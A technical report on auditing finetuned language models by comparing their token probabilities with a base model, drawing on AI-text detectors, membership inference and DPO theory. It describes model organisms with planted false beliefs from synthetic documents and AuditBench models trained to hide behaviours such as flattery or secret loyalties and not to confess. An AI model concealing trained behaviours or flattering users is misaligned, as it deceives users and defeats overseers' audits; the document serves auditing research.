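# Using AI-text detection methods to find what a finetune taught a language model

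## Detecting AI-written text and auditing a finetuned model

A detector of AI-written text is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Some detectors do this only by calculating how predictable the passage's words are to one or two language models. An auditor with a model and an earlier version of it can use the same calculations to compare the probabilities both give to the same text and look for traces of what the model learned in between. For instance, a model trained on documents about cake may give the word "cake" a higher probability than the earlier version does, even in passages unrelated to baking.

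### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer does the cutting, and different model families often use different ones. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which in many current models has more than 100,000 entries. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

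p(v) = exp(logit of v) / Σ exp(logit of w), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

A program generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the end, and repeating. To score an existing text, it instead looks up the probability that the model gave to the actual next token at each position.

Multiplying the probabilities of every token on a page gives a number too small to work with easily, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. A log-probability is zero for a certainty and negative for anything less. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), Google's Gemini model labeled a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. It gave "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214 (about 98%), "Positive" −4.8219 (about 0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (about 0.4%).

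Perplexity condenses the log-probabilities of a whole text into one number. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define log-perplexity as the average negative log-probability per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) ), for a text of L tokens.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079. These average −1.386, so the text's perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If further training raised the last two probabilities to 0.5, the perplexity would fall to 2.

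Perplexity is an average, which makes texts of different lengths comparable but can hide a large local change. Suppose one token in a 300-token passage goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 and the others don't change. That token's log-probability rises by 6.2, but the passage's perplexity falls by only about 2%. An auditor looking for a single planted name would find it much more easily in the token's own score than in the passage's perplexity.

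### Finetuning and model organisms

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Finetuning is any further training on new data. It includes turning a text predictor into a chat assistant, as well as narrower jobs such as teaching an assistant the vocabulary of one profession. In this report, the base model is the model that a given round of finetuning started from, even if it was already a chat assistant. (Elsewhere, the term often means a model with no chat training.) The reference model is the one the auditor compares with the finetuned model. It is usually the base model, but an auditor who cannot get the base model has to use a related model instead.

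Auditors compare a finetuned model with its base model because the base model already did most of what the finetuned model does. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that finetuning, which typically takes a small fraction of the computation of the original training, mostly reweights behaviours already present. An auditor who looks only at the finetuned model has to pick out what is new from everything else. Subtracting the base model removes much of what was already there. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing.

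Researchers test audit methods on models they have finetuned to have a chosen behaviour, so that they already know what the audit should find. These models are called model organisms, a term from biology. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 33 of them. Twenty had learned false facts. Six were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, which makes a model misbehave in other areas too. Another six gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

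The twenty models with false facts were made by synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that assert chosen claims. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. One of its false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and supporting reasons. A language model then proposes types of document that might exist in that world (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), suggests ideas for documents of each type, and writes the documents, which it then criticises and revises. In the main experiments, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested the belief indirectly, for example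 by asking the model to write code for a smart oven. The finetuned models mostly acted on what they had learned, except where the claim flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

The volume of text can be large. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 key facts and generates 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea yields between one and ten documents. Training on so much text about one subject tends to make a model mention it where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues added the web pages, and a tag at the start of every synthetic document, because without them the finetuned model was too likely to bring up the planted fact when answering unrelated questions. Auditors can use these stray mentions as evidence, so how hard a model organism is to audit depends partly on how carefully it was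 made.

Model organisms can also be trained to have behaviours instead of facts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained the models not to confess when asked. Some learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it and others from chat transcripts in which an assistant displayed it. The models trained on documents were easier to audit, so a good score on organisms of that type is weaker evidence about finetuning in general than it looks.

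### Two tasks with opposite unknowns

Someone running an AI-text detector has little besides the passage itself. They need a yes-or-no answer on whether a model wrote it, without knowing who the writer is or, if it was a model, which model and prompt were used. A false alarm is more serious than a miss because it may brand an honest student a cheat. Hans and colleagues note that commercial detectors had wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers. They therefore judge detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or one human text in ten thousand. At that rate, Binoculars, their 2024 detector built on two closely related models, caught over 90% of the ChatGPT samples in their tests.

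An auditor has both models and knows which one was finetuned, but doesn't know what the finetuning was about. In Kocher and colleagues' setup, the auditor gets the base model, its finetuned version, and a stock of general web text to run them on, but no information about the finetuning data. The auditor can choose random web pages, documents on a suspected topic, or passages the models generate. The auditor can also use thousands of these texts, whereas a detector often has to judge a few hundred words that somebody else picked.

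An auditor needs evidence of what the finetuning taught the model, such as a list of words, a set of passages, or a sentence naming a drug that does not exist. A yes-or-no answer about whether the model's probabilities changed would be nearly worthless, because finetuning changes them and the auditor already knows the model was finetuned. Kocher and colleagues therefore evaluate their method by giving the list of words it produces to an AI agent, which questions the original and finetuned models and describes what the finetuning was for. Another model, which has the true answer, scores the description from 1 to 5.

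Errors also matter less, at least at this stage. An irrelevant word in a list of a hundred wastes a follow-up question, and Kocher and colleagues observe that even a small share of relevant words can be enough to identify the subject. A detector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value in an audit. A statistic may separate human from machine text almost perfectly by adding up small differences over hundreds of tokens, even if no single token is informative to an auditor.

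### What the auditor can see

Policy papers usually sort access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put log-probabilities, logits and a limited view of the model's internal states all in the grey-box class. For comparing two models that class is too broad, because some methods run on full logits and fail on a short list of log-probabilities. A finer division is more useful:

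| What the auditor receives from each model | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Asking questions, collecting many replies, estimating common probabilities by counting |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | Comparing the leading candidates at each step |
| Full logits for any text | Scoring any passage, comparing every token in the vocabulary, combining two models' predictions during generation |
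| Weights | All of the above, and reading or altering the model's internal states |

Text-only access is common in commercial services. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a documentation page on using Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists requests for log-probabilities as ignored and the corresponding response field as always empty. An auditor with text-only access can still estimate probabilities by sampling the same position repeatedly, but rare tokens require many samples. Distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from 0.002 by two standard errors takes about 12,000 samples from each model, for one token in one context. With logits, the auditor can get both probabilities exactly from one run of each model.

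The Gemini feature that Dong describes, an example of the next level, returns between 1 and 20 alternatives for each token, with their log-probabilities. It scores only tokens that the model generates, but ranking existing passages requires scores for text that the auditor supplies. It also doesn't show when finetuning has lifted a token from five-thousandth place to five-hundredth, although such a shift may be the clearest trace of the finetuning. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) state in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* that their method, which needs logits from both models, does not apply where a service exposes only the top few probabilities or none.

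Companies have a reason to withhold logits. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can analyse log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Comparisons that need full logits are therefore easiest for the developer's own staff, or for anyone when both models' weights are public.

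Anyone with a model's weights can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally between reading a token and predicting the next. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* ran base and finetuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. Adding that average to the finetuned model's activations as it generated text made its output resemble its training data. An AI agent with these results identified the broad purpose of the finetuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

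However, more access to a model does not guarantee a better audit. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigating agent various tools and counted how often it named the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used only text. A helper model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them outside the chat format, and success rose to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did less well, and one that steered the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. Those activation tools examined the audited model without comparing it to a base model, so the result is stronger evidence against internal access itself than against such comparisons. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might use the same evidence better.

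### Ranking, comparing and generating

The methods that compare probabilities all start with the difference between two models' scores for the same token in the same context. They differ in where the auditor looks for that difference and in what they output.

An auditor with a large collection of text can score each passage with both the original and finetuned models, rank the passages by how much finetuning raised their likelihood, and read from the top. The passages are ordinary prose, so they are easy to judge, but the method works only if the collection contains something close to what the model learned.

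Comparing token scores removes that condition. Diff Mining (Kocher et al.) runs the original and finetuned models on ordinary web text and compares the scores they give every possible next token, whether or not it appears in the text. It then lists the tokens whose scores finetuning raised most consistently. The list contains only single words, so the auditor has to guess what connects them.

The pair of models can also generate the text, so the auditor doesn't need a collection of text to start with. Contrastive Decoding Diffing, a method from Brzozowski and colleagues, starts from a short opening (a prefill) such as "The" or "In" and exaggerates the difference between the two models at each new token. It produces whole sentences, which sometimes contain names and figures from the training documents.

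## The likelihood ratio as a test and as a search

The log-likelihood ratio is one model's log-probability for a text minus another's. Detectors approximate it using one model and some stand-in for human writing, while an auditor calculates it from the finetuned model and its base. No other statistic is better for deciding which of two known sources produced a text, but an audit is a different problem, and only part of that guarantee applies to it.

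### The best test between two known sources

Suppose we have to decide whether a text x came from the base model or the finetuned model. The base model produces x with probability B(x), and the finetuned model produces it with probability F(x). Any test amounts to a list of texts to label "finetuned". The test's false-alarm rate is how often the base model would produce a listed text, which is the sum of B(x) over the list. Its detection rate is how often the finetuned model would produce one, which is the sum of F(x) over the same list.

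In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best list consists of the texts with the highest ratios F(x)/B(x), a result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The tester chooses the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, then sets a threshold k so that listing the texts with F(x)/B(x) above k gives exactly that rate. No other test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate.

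The proof works like spending a budget. Each text on the list costs B(x) in false alarms and returns F(x) in detections. Compare the ratio test's list with any rival list that costs no more, and cross out the texts that are on both. What is left of the ratio test's list costs at least as much as what is left of the rival's. Every text in it returns more than k per unit of cost, and every text left on the rival's list returns k at most. The ratio test's remainder therefore returns at least as much in total. (If several texts tie at the threshold, the tester may have to choose among them at random to spend the allowance exactly.)

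The probability under the finetuned model alone would be a worse guide than the likelihood ratio. Say finetuning has raised the probability of "cake" in some context from 0.1% to 2% and scaled every other word down in proportion. Listing "cake" falsely flags 0.1% of the original model's outputs and catches 2% of the finetuned model's. A word that went from 4% to 3.92% is still more likely than "cake" under the finetuned model, but listing it falsely flags 4% and catches 3.92%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

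### How much evidence a text contains

The probability of a long text is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

log F(x)/B(x) = Σ [ log F(token i, given the tokens before it) − log B(token i, given the tokens before it) ]

Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the texts, so a threshold on the sum gives the same test. The average of this sum over texts that the finetuned model generates is the KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler):

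KL(F ‖ B) = Σ F(x) × log( F(x)/B(x) ), where the sum runs over every possible text.

It is zero if the two models agree on everything and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

In the "cake" example, each occurrence of the word has a log ratio of log(0.02/0.001), or 3.0. A context with any other word has a log ratio of log(0.98/0.999), or −0.019. The finetuned model produces "cake" 2% of the time, so the average log ratio is 0.02 × 3.0 − 0.98 × 0.019, or about 0.041 nats per context.

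An observer who starts with even odds adds each log ratio to the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, and 4.6 divided by 0.041 is about 112. After 112 independent contexts like this one, the observer can therefore expect odds of 100 to 1 that the finetuned model is the source. That is an average on the logarithmic scale, and single runs vary widely around it:

| Times "cake" appears in 112 contexts | How often this happens with the finetuned model | Resulting odds that the source is the finetuned model |
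|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 1 | 24% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 48 to 1 |
| 3 | 20% | about 990 to 1 |
| 4 or more | 19% | over 20,000 to 1 |

The odds stay below 100 to 1 in about six runs out of ten, and in one out of ten they favor the wrong hypothesis. Most of the evidence comes from a few chance observations.

KL divergence also depends on which model produced the text. If the base model did, the absence of a word that is rare under either model is only weak evidence for it. The expected evidence is about 0.016 nats per context, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 takes about 284 contexts.

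These numbers apply to an observer who sees only text. An auditor with access to the logits can measure the change from 0.001 to 0.02 without waiting for "cake" to appear.

### One theorem for detection and membership inference

A detector makes the same choice between two sources, with human writers in place of the base model. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, and researchers have mostly used it to look for leaked personal information and copyrighted work. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions, detection and membership inference have the same best statistic, P(x)/Q(x), where P is the distribution of texts that the model generates and Q is the true distribution of human-written text.

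In detection, the text came from either Q or P. Both are single distributions, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma their likelihood ratio is the best test. The only obstacle is that nobody can compute Q in practice.

The ratio is harder to justify as a test of membership in the training data, because a training text and a text the model never saw may both be human-written. The argument is that standard cross-entropy training is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation, so with unlimited capacity and data, the model's probabilities converge to those of the training texts. P(x) can then serve as the probability of x under the hypothesis that x is a training text, and dividing it by Q(x) gives the same ratio as before.

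An appendix to one version of the paper makes this more exact by assuming that the model fits its training set perfectly, so a text with c copies among N training texts gets probability c/N. Under one hypothesis, all N texts are random draws from human writing. Under the other, N − 1 are random draws and somebody put x in deliberately. Once we know c, the number of copies of x, the other texts are random draws under either hypothesis, so nothing else about the model helps to decide between the two hypotheses.

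If every text is a random draw, c follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability Q(x). If somebody inserted x, c is one plus a binomial count with N − 1 trials and the same success probability. Dividing the probability of c in the second case by its probability in the first gives (c/N)/Q(x). Since c/N is P(x), this is the ratio in the theorem.

Useful language models do not fit their training data perfectly. They give some probability to sentences outside that data, and they typically train on it only once. A model with a perfect fit would give zero probability to every text outside its training set, so it could only recite, and non-members could be identified without Q. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some other estimate may work better than P(x) for membership inference. The theorem is therefore exact for detection, but for membership inference it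 describes an ideal case, which explains why the methods are similar.

One version of the paper also gives the statistic as the sum of the log-probabilities under P divided by the sum under Q. The logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is the first sum minus the second, and the optimality proof supports this difference, not the quotient. The two can order texts differently. Suppose one text has log-probabilities of −100 under the model and −110 under human writing, and another has −10 and −15. The differences are 10 and 5, so ranking by the lemma's statistic puts the first text as more likely to be the model's. The quotients are 0.91 and 0.67, and a lower quotient means stronger evidence for the model, so ranking by quotient puts the second text first.

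### Does the limit on accuracy apply to membership?

The theorem comes with a ceiling on how well any test can do. Define a test's advantage as its accuracy minus the 50% that guessing would achieve when both answers are equally common. Koike and colleagues give this bound:

advantage ≤ √( KL(Q ‖ P) / 8 )

The best possible advantage is half the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of texts. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the bound on the advantage is half that square root.

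Both steps concern detection, which means telling P's texts from Q's. In membership inference, the positive cases are training texts, which the model did not generate. The relevant distance is between the training set and human writing in general, and it can be large even if P is nearly identical to Q.

A constructed case makes the gap clear. Imagine that the training texts together account for one millionth of all human writing, and that training doubled the probability of each one and lowered everything else very slightly. KL(Q ‖ P) is then about 0.0000003 nats, and the bound would allow an accuracy of at most 50.02%. But anyone who could compute the ratio would see that it is 2 for training texts and just under 1 for all others, and would be right almost every time. The bound therefore does not hold for membership in general. (It does hold in the perfect-fit case, but only because the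 KL divergence is infinite there and the bound excludes nothing.)

An auditor who measures a tiny average divergence on ordinary web pages can't conclude that finetuning did little, because the change may be concentrated in texts that rarely come up.

The bound is also loose for detection. An advantage can't exceed 0.5, so the bound rules nothing out once the divergence over the whole text reaches 2 nats. In the "cake" example, where each context adds 0.041 nats, the divergence reaches 2 nats after 49 contexts.

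### How well the methods transfer

If both tasks share a best statistic, a method that approximates it well should do well on both. Koike and colleagues tested this on 15 methods, including membership attacks, text detectors and simple baselines such as the average log-probability. Some replace Q with an outside reference, such as another model or a table of word frequencies. Others use the model's average log-probability for slightly altered versions of the text. Researchers in the two fields had published the same calculation in 2023 under two names, the Neighborhood attack for membership and DetectGPT for detection.

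To test membership inference, the researchers used MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. MIMIR takes members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, and filters out overlapping passages. The main comparison covers five kinds of prose and five Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. To test AI-text detection, they used RAID, which contains human and generated text in eight genres. The generators in the main comparison were GPT-2 XL, MPT-30B-Chat and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, all several years old.

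The researchers ranked the methods on each task and compared the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 across all 15 methods and 0.78 among the ten that did best on the membership task. Binoculars, a detector from Hans and colleagues that divides a text's log-perplexity by the cross-entropy between two models' predictions, had the best average on both tasks.

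A rank correlation, however, contains no information about how good the methods are. For that, the paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50 and perfection 100. The table shows the averages for five of the methods, with the largest Pythia model as the target for membership:

| Method | What it calculates | Membership | Detection |
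|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Log-probability, compared with what the model's own predictions would lead one to expect | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Binoculars | Surprise, adjusted by means of a second model | 57.5 | 99.9 |
| Min-K%++ | A similar comparison for the least likely fifth of the tokens | 57.4 | 98.4 |
| Reference | Log-probability minus a smaller model's | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| Loss | Average log-probability alone | 55.1 | 97.3 |

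The membership scores are close to chance, and lower for smaller models. With the 160-million-parameter model, even Binoculars averaged 51.3. The methods' ranking on this task depends on differences of a point or two. A correlation of 0.66 is good evidence that the same kinds of calculation help with both tasks, but nobody could use these attacks to establish that a particular prose document was in the Pile. Computer code was an exception, with scores up to 87.6, but the main comparison leaves it out.

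Detection is nearly solved under these conditions, where the detector has access to the generator's own probabilities, but it is much less reliable without them. Binoculars scored 51.2 on news articles by GPT-4 when the smallest Pythia model was used in place of the generator.

The Reference method is closest to what an auditor does, because it subtracts one model's log-probability from another's. It ranks among the better methods at membership and very low at detection. In six of the 24 combinations of genre and generator it scored below 50, meaning that it tended to rank human text as more machine-like than machine text. The likely reason is the choice of reference, since the ratio is optimal only with the right denominator. For GPT-2 XL, for example, the reference was GPT-2 Small, a smaller model from the same family that also assigns high probability to machine-written text. Subtracting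 its log-probability therefore removes much of what makes such text recognisable.

### What changes in an audit

An auditor who has the base model doesn't need to approximate the denominator, because the base model is the other possible source of the text. The auditor can therefore calculate the exact optimal statistic for deciding whether the finetune or the base model wrote a text, whereas a detector of AI text can only approximate its own. The subtraction that ruins the Reference method as a detector helps here, because the auditor wants to remove whatever the two models have in common.

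The likelihood ratio also cancels a general preference for machine-written text if the base model has it to the same degree. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) found that membership attacks on language models wrongly identify synthetic text as training data, wherever the text came from. An auditor who scored generated passages with the finetuned model alone could make the same mistake and conclude that the model was trained on them. The ratio doesn't cancel the preference if finetuning turned a plain text predictor into a chat assistant, because the model then learned a chat assistant's style during finetuning.

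The auditor, however, takes thousands of texts, most of them written by neither model, ranks them by the ratio, and reads from the top. The lemma is about deciding which of two known sources produced a single text, using a threshold set in advance. It doesn't guarantee anything about the highest scores in a large collection, some of which will be high by chance. Of a million texts generated by the base model, as many as 10,000 can have a ratio of 100 or more.

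There is an argument for ranking by the ratio anyway, if finetuning works roughly like mixing. Suppose the finetuned model behaves like the base model most of the time and reproduces the style and content of its new training documents a small fraction ε of the time. If T(x) is the probability of x among those documents, then

F(x)/B(x) = (1 − ε) + ε × T(x)/B(x)

The left side rises whenever T(x)/B(x) does, so both rank texts in the same order. T(x)/B(x) is the Neyman–Pearson ratio for telling training documents from the base model's ordinary output. The auditor can't calculate it without the training documents, but can get the same ranking by calculating the left side from the two models.

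With ε at 1%, a text that is 1,000 times more likely among the training documents than under the base model has a ratio of about 11, while a text entirely unlike the training documents has a ratio of 0.99. Irrelevant texts would therefore cluster just below 1, and relevant texts would score noticeably higher.

Unlike a simple mixture, real finetuning can also change punctuation, the length of answers or the treatment of related subjects, and any of these changes can move a text up the list. The argument also applies to separating training-like texts from the base model's own output, and web pages are a close substitute for that output only if the base model predicts them well. A chat model may give a low probability to an ordinary forum post, and a modest change in how the finetuned model predicts forum posts could then put many of them near the top.

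Auditing a finetune should be easier than the membership test on MIMIR, where attacks scored poorly. Those attacks had to recognise one document among the vast number that a model had been trained on, typically once each. A finetuning set is far smaller, and in many model organisms every document supports the same few claims, as in Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents per planted falsehood. The auditor also needs to find only the subject, so a new passage about baking at 450 °F is as useful as an actual training document.

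### When the finetuning was reinforcement learning

The models discussed so far were trained to imitate documents. Developers also finetune models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this kind of training, the log ratio is also a record of what the training rewarded.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the finetuned model F should then maximise

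average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(F ‖ B),

where the average is over F's own answers to x, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective and its known solution:

F*(y given x) = B(y given x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of B(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled.

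One way to see why this is the optimum, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, also uses, is to rewrite the objective as a single divergence. The definition of F* can be rearranged to give log B = log F* − r/β + log Z(x). Putting this in place of log B inside the penalty makes the reward terms cancel, which leaves

−β × KL(F ‖ F*) + β × log Z(x).

The second term doesn't depend on F. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when F equals F*, so F* is the best that training can do. Taking the logarithm of its formula gives the log ratio:

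log( F*(y given x) / B(y given x) ) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

For a given prompt, log Z(x) is the same for every answer, so ranking the answers by log ratio also ranks them by reward. If β is 0.1 and two answers to the same prompt have log ratios of 4 and −6, their rewards differ by 0.1 × 10, or 1. An auditor who doesn't know β can still recover the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

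Across prompts, the log ratio can rank answers in a different order from their rewards. Suppose that a developer rewards flattery and that β is 1. One prompt asks for a poem about the user's dog. Every answer the base model would give is already flattering and gets a reward of 5, so training leaves the probabilities unchanged and every answer has a log ratio of 0. Another prompt asks for criticism of an essay. Only 10% of the base model's answers flatter, and these get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Z(x) is then 0.1 × e + 0.9, or 1.17, and a flattering answer has a log ratio of 1 − log(1.17), or 0.84. Its probability has risen from 10% to 23%. If answers to both prompts are sorted by log ratio, the flattering answers about the essay, with a reward of 1, come above the dog poems, with a reward of 5.

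The log ratio measures how an answer compares with the other answers the base model might have given to that prompt. If the base model already behaved in the rewarded way, the ratio reveals little or nothing about that behavior, however high the reward.

No calculation on the two models can recover the missing term. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal model unchanged. Two developers could therefore use reward functions that differ by 100 points for every answer to some prompts and end up with identical models. The two models can still be used to calculate the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, because the prompt's term cancels, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also sets out.

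Direct preference optimization, a training method proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this cancellation. It needs no separate reward function because the log ratio times β acts as an implicit reward. Each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer's log ratio exceeds the other's. Since training only compares answers to the same prompt, it gives the auditor no basis for comparing log ratios between prompts.

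The identity is exact only if the model has reached the optimum and the auditor compares it with the penalty's reference model. Stopping training early, or using a reference model from an earlier stage, adds differences unrelated to the reward. For a model trained this way, the auditor can still rank thousands of prompts and answers together to find where its behaviour changed most. To find out what the developer rewarded, it is better to collect many answers to one prompt, sort them by log ratio, and compare the top of the list with the bottom.

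## Correcting for text that is hard to predict

A detector of AI-written text has no exact model of human writing to put in the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The simplest workaround is to omit the denominator and flag any text with low perplexity. This often works because text written by a language model tends to be easy for other language models to predict. But perplexity also depends on what the text is about.

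Hans and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4 replied with a paragraph about a "Dr. Capy Cosmos" and his work on black holes. Anyone who had seen the request would expect those words, but a detector has only the reply. Its log-perplexity under Falcon, the open model used for scoring, was 2.20, well above the averages for both human and machine text, so a perplexity threshold would attribute it to a person. A threshold can just as easily attribute human text to a machine. If a person continues "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6", the text has a very low perplexity.

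An auditor who looked only at the finetuned model's perplexity would have the same problem. A passage about a drug that exists only in the finetuning documents may still be harder to predict than a weather report, even if finetuning has made the passage a thousand times more likely.

### The Binoculars score

Binoculars divides the surprise of the actual text by the surprise to be expected at the same positions. (The surprise of a token is its negative log-probability, in nats.) The main experiments used Falcon-7B, a plain text predictor, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version finetuned to follow instructions. Binoculars therefore already compares a finetuned model with its base model, though for another purpose. With F for the finetuned model and B for the base model, the score is

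Binoculars score = [ −(1/L) × Σ log F(token i) ] / [ −(1/L) × Σ Σ B(v) × log F(v) ]

The outer sums run over the L tokens of the text, the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and every probability is conditional on the tokens before position i.

The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under the finetuned model. For the denominator, the program takes the negative log of the probability that the finetuned model assigns to each possible next token, then averages these values using the base model's probabilities as weights. Hans and colleagues call the result the log cross-perplexity. It depends on the actual text only as context, and the two models must have the same tokenizer.

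Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the finetuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Their surprises under the finetuned model are 0.22 and 1.61, so the expected surprise is 0.92. The ratio for this position alone is 0.24 if the text continues with the more likely token and 1.76 if it continues with the other.

The capybara passage scored 0.73. Its log-perplexity of 2.20 was high, but the expected value at those positions was about 3.0, so the words were less surprising than expected in that context. Hans and colleagues classify any text scoring below 0.901 as machine text. Human text averages about 1, and random strings of tokens average about 1.35.

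The correction needs a reasonable amount of text. Hugging Face's *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Binoculars* (2024), a step-by-step reimplementation, scores the whole capybara passage at 0.76 but its first 100 characters at 1.04, which is on the human side of the threshold. The surprise of single tokens in that opening ranges from 0.03 to 11.5 nats, so a few odd words can outweigh the rest.

Hans and colleagues also tested the correction by asking a Llama 2 chat model to write in the voice of Carl Sagan, in a less robotic style, or like a pirate. The pirate style had the largest effect, raising the share of missed texts by only one percentage point.

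### Which model supplies which probabilities

The paper is inconsistent about the order of the two models. In its general formula, the model in the numerator also supplies the weights in the denominator, and the other model supplies the logarithms. The surrounding text describes the reverse, with the numerator's model scoring the other model's predictions.

The experiments followed the text. An appendix lists Falcon-7B-Instruct for the numerator, and Falcon-7B followed by Falcon-7B-Instruct for the denominator. In the researchers' code on Hugging Face, the cross-entropy function takes probabilities from the first model passed to it and logarithms from the second. Together these give the formula above, and the reimplementation uses the same order.

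The order probably matters little for detection, because the two denominators are close when the models make similar predictions. But in an audit, the order can determine whether the finetuned model's own text scores above or below 1.

### Rewriting the text, or redrawing each token

Two other detectors estimate the expected surprise in different ways. *DetectGPT* (2023) compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model, T5, which fills in blanks, replaces about 15% of the tokens. The scoring model then calculates the log-probability of the altered passage, and the program repeats this about a hundred times. The score is

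log p(x) − average of log p(altered x)

DetectGPT scores a text by how much its log-probability drops, on average, when the text is slightly altered. The hypothesis is that a model's own text sits near a local peak of its log-probability, so almost any alteration makes the text less likely. Human text is not at such a peak, so its average change should be close to zero. Dividing the score by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities improved AUROC by about 0.02.

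In Hans and colleagues' test, DetectGPT gave the capybara passage a score of 0.14, below the threshold of 0.17, and so classified it as human-written. DetectGPT is also slow, because changing one token changes the context of every later token, so the scoring model has to process each altered passage from the beginning.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid the repeated scoring by leaving the context alone. At each position, they draw alternatives to the actual token from a model's predictions but keep the original text before it. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all the alternatives, so 10,000 draws cost hardly more than one. The score is

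(log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of the redrawn tokens, added up over the passage. Both can also be calculated exactly, without drawing anything.

An example from *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts such detectors to proprietary models, illustrates the arithmetic. After the word "President", a model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. If 28 other words share the remaining 0.28 equally, the mean log-probability of a redrawn word is −2.24, with a standard deviation of 1.52. "Joe" has a log-probability of −0.99, so it scores +0.8. Each of the 28 rarer words has a log-probability of −4.61, so it scores −1.6.

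Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use the same estimate of expected surprise. If Falcon-7B supplies the redrawn tokens and Falcon-7B-Instruct scores them, −μ divided by the number of tokens is exactly the denominator of the Binoculars score. Binoculars divides the actual surprise by this estimate, whereas Fast-DetectGPT takes the difference between the two and expresses it in standard deviations.

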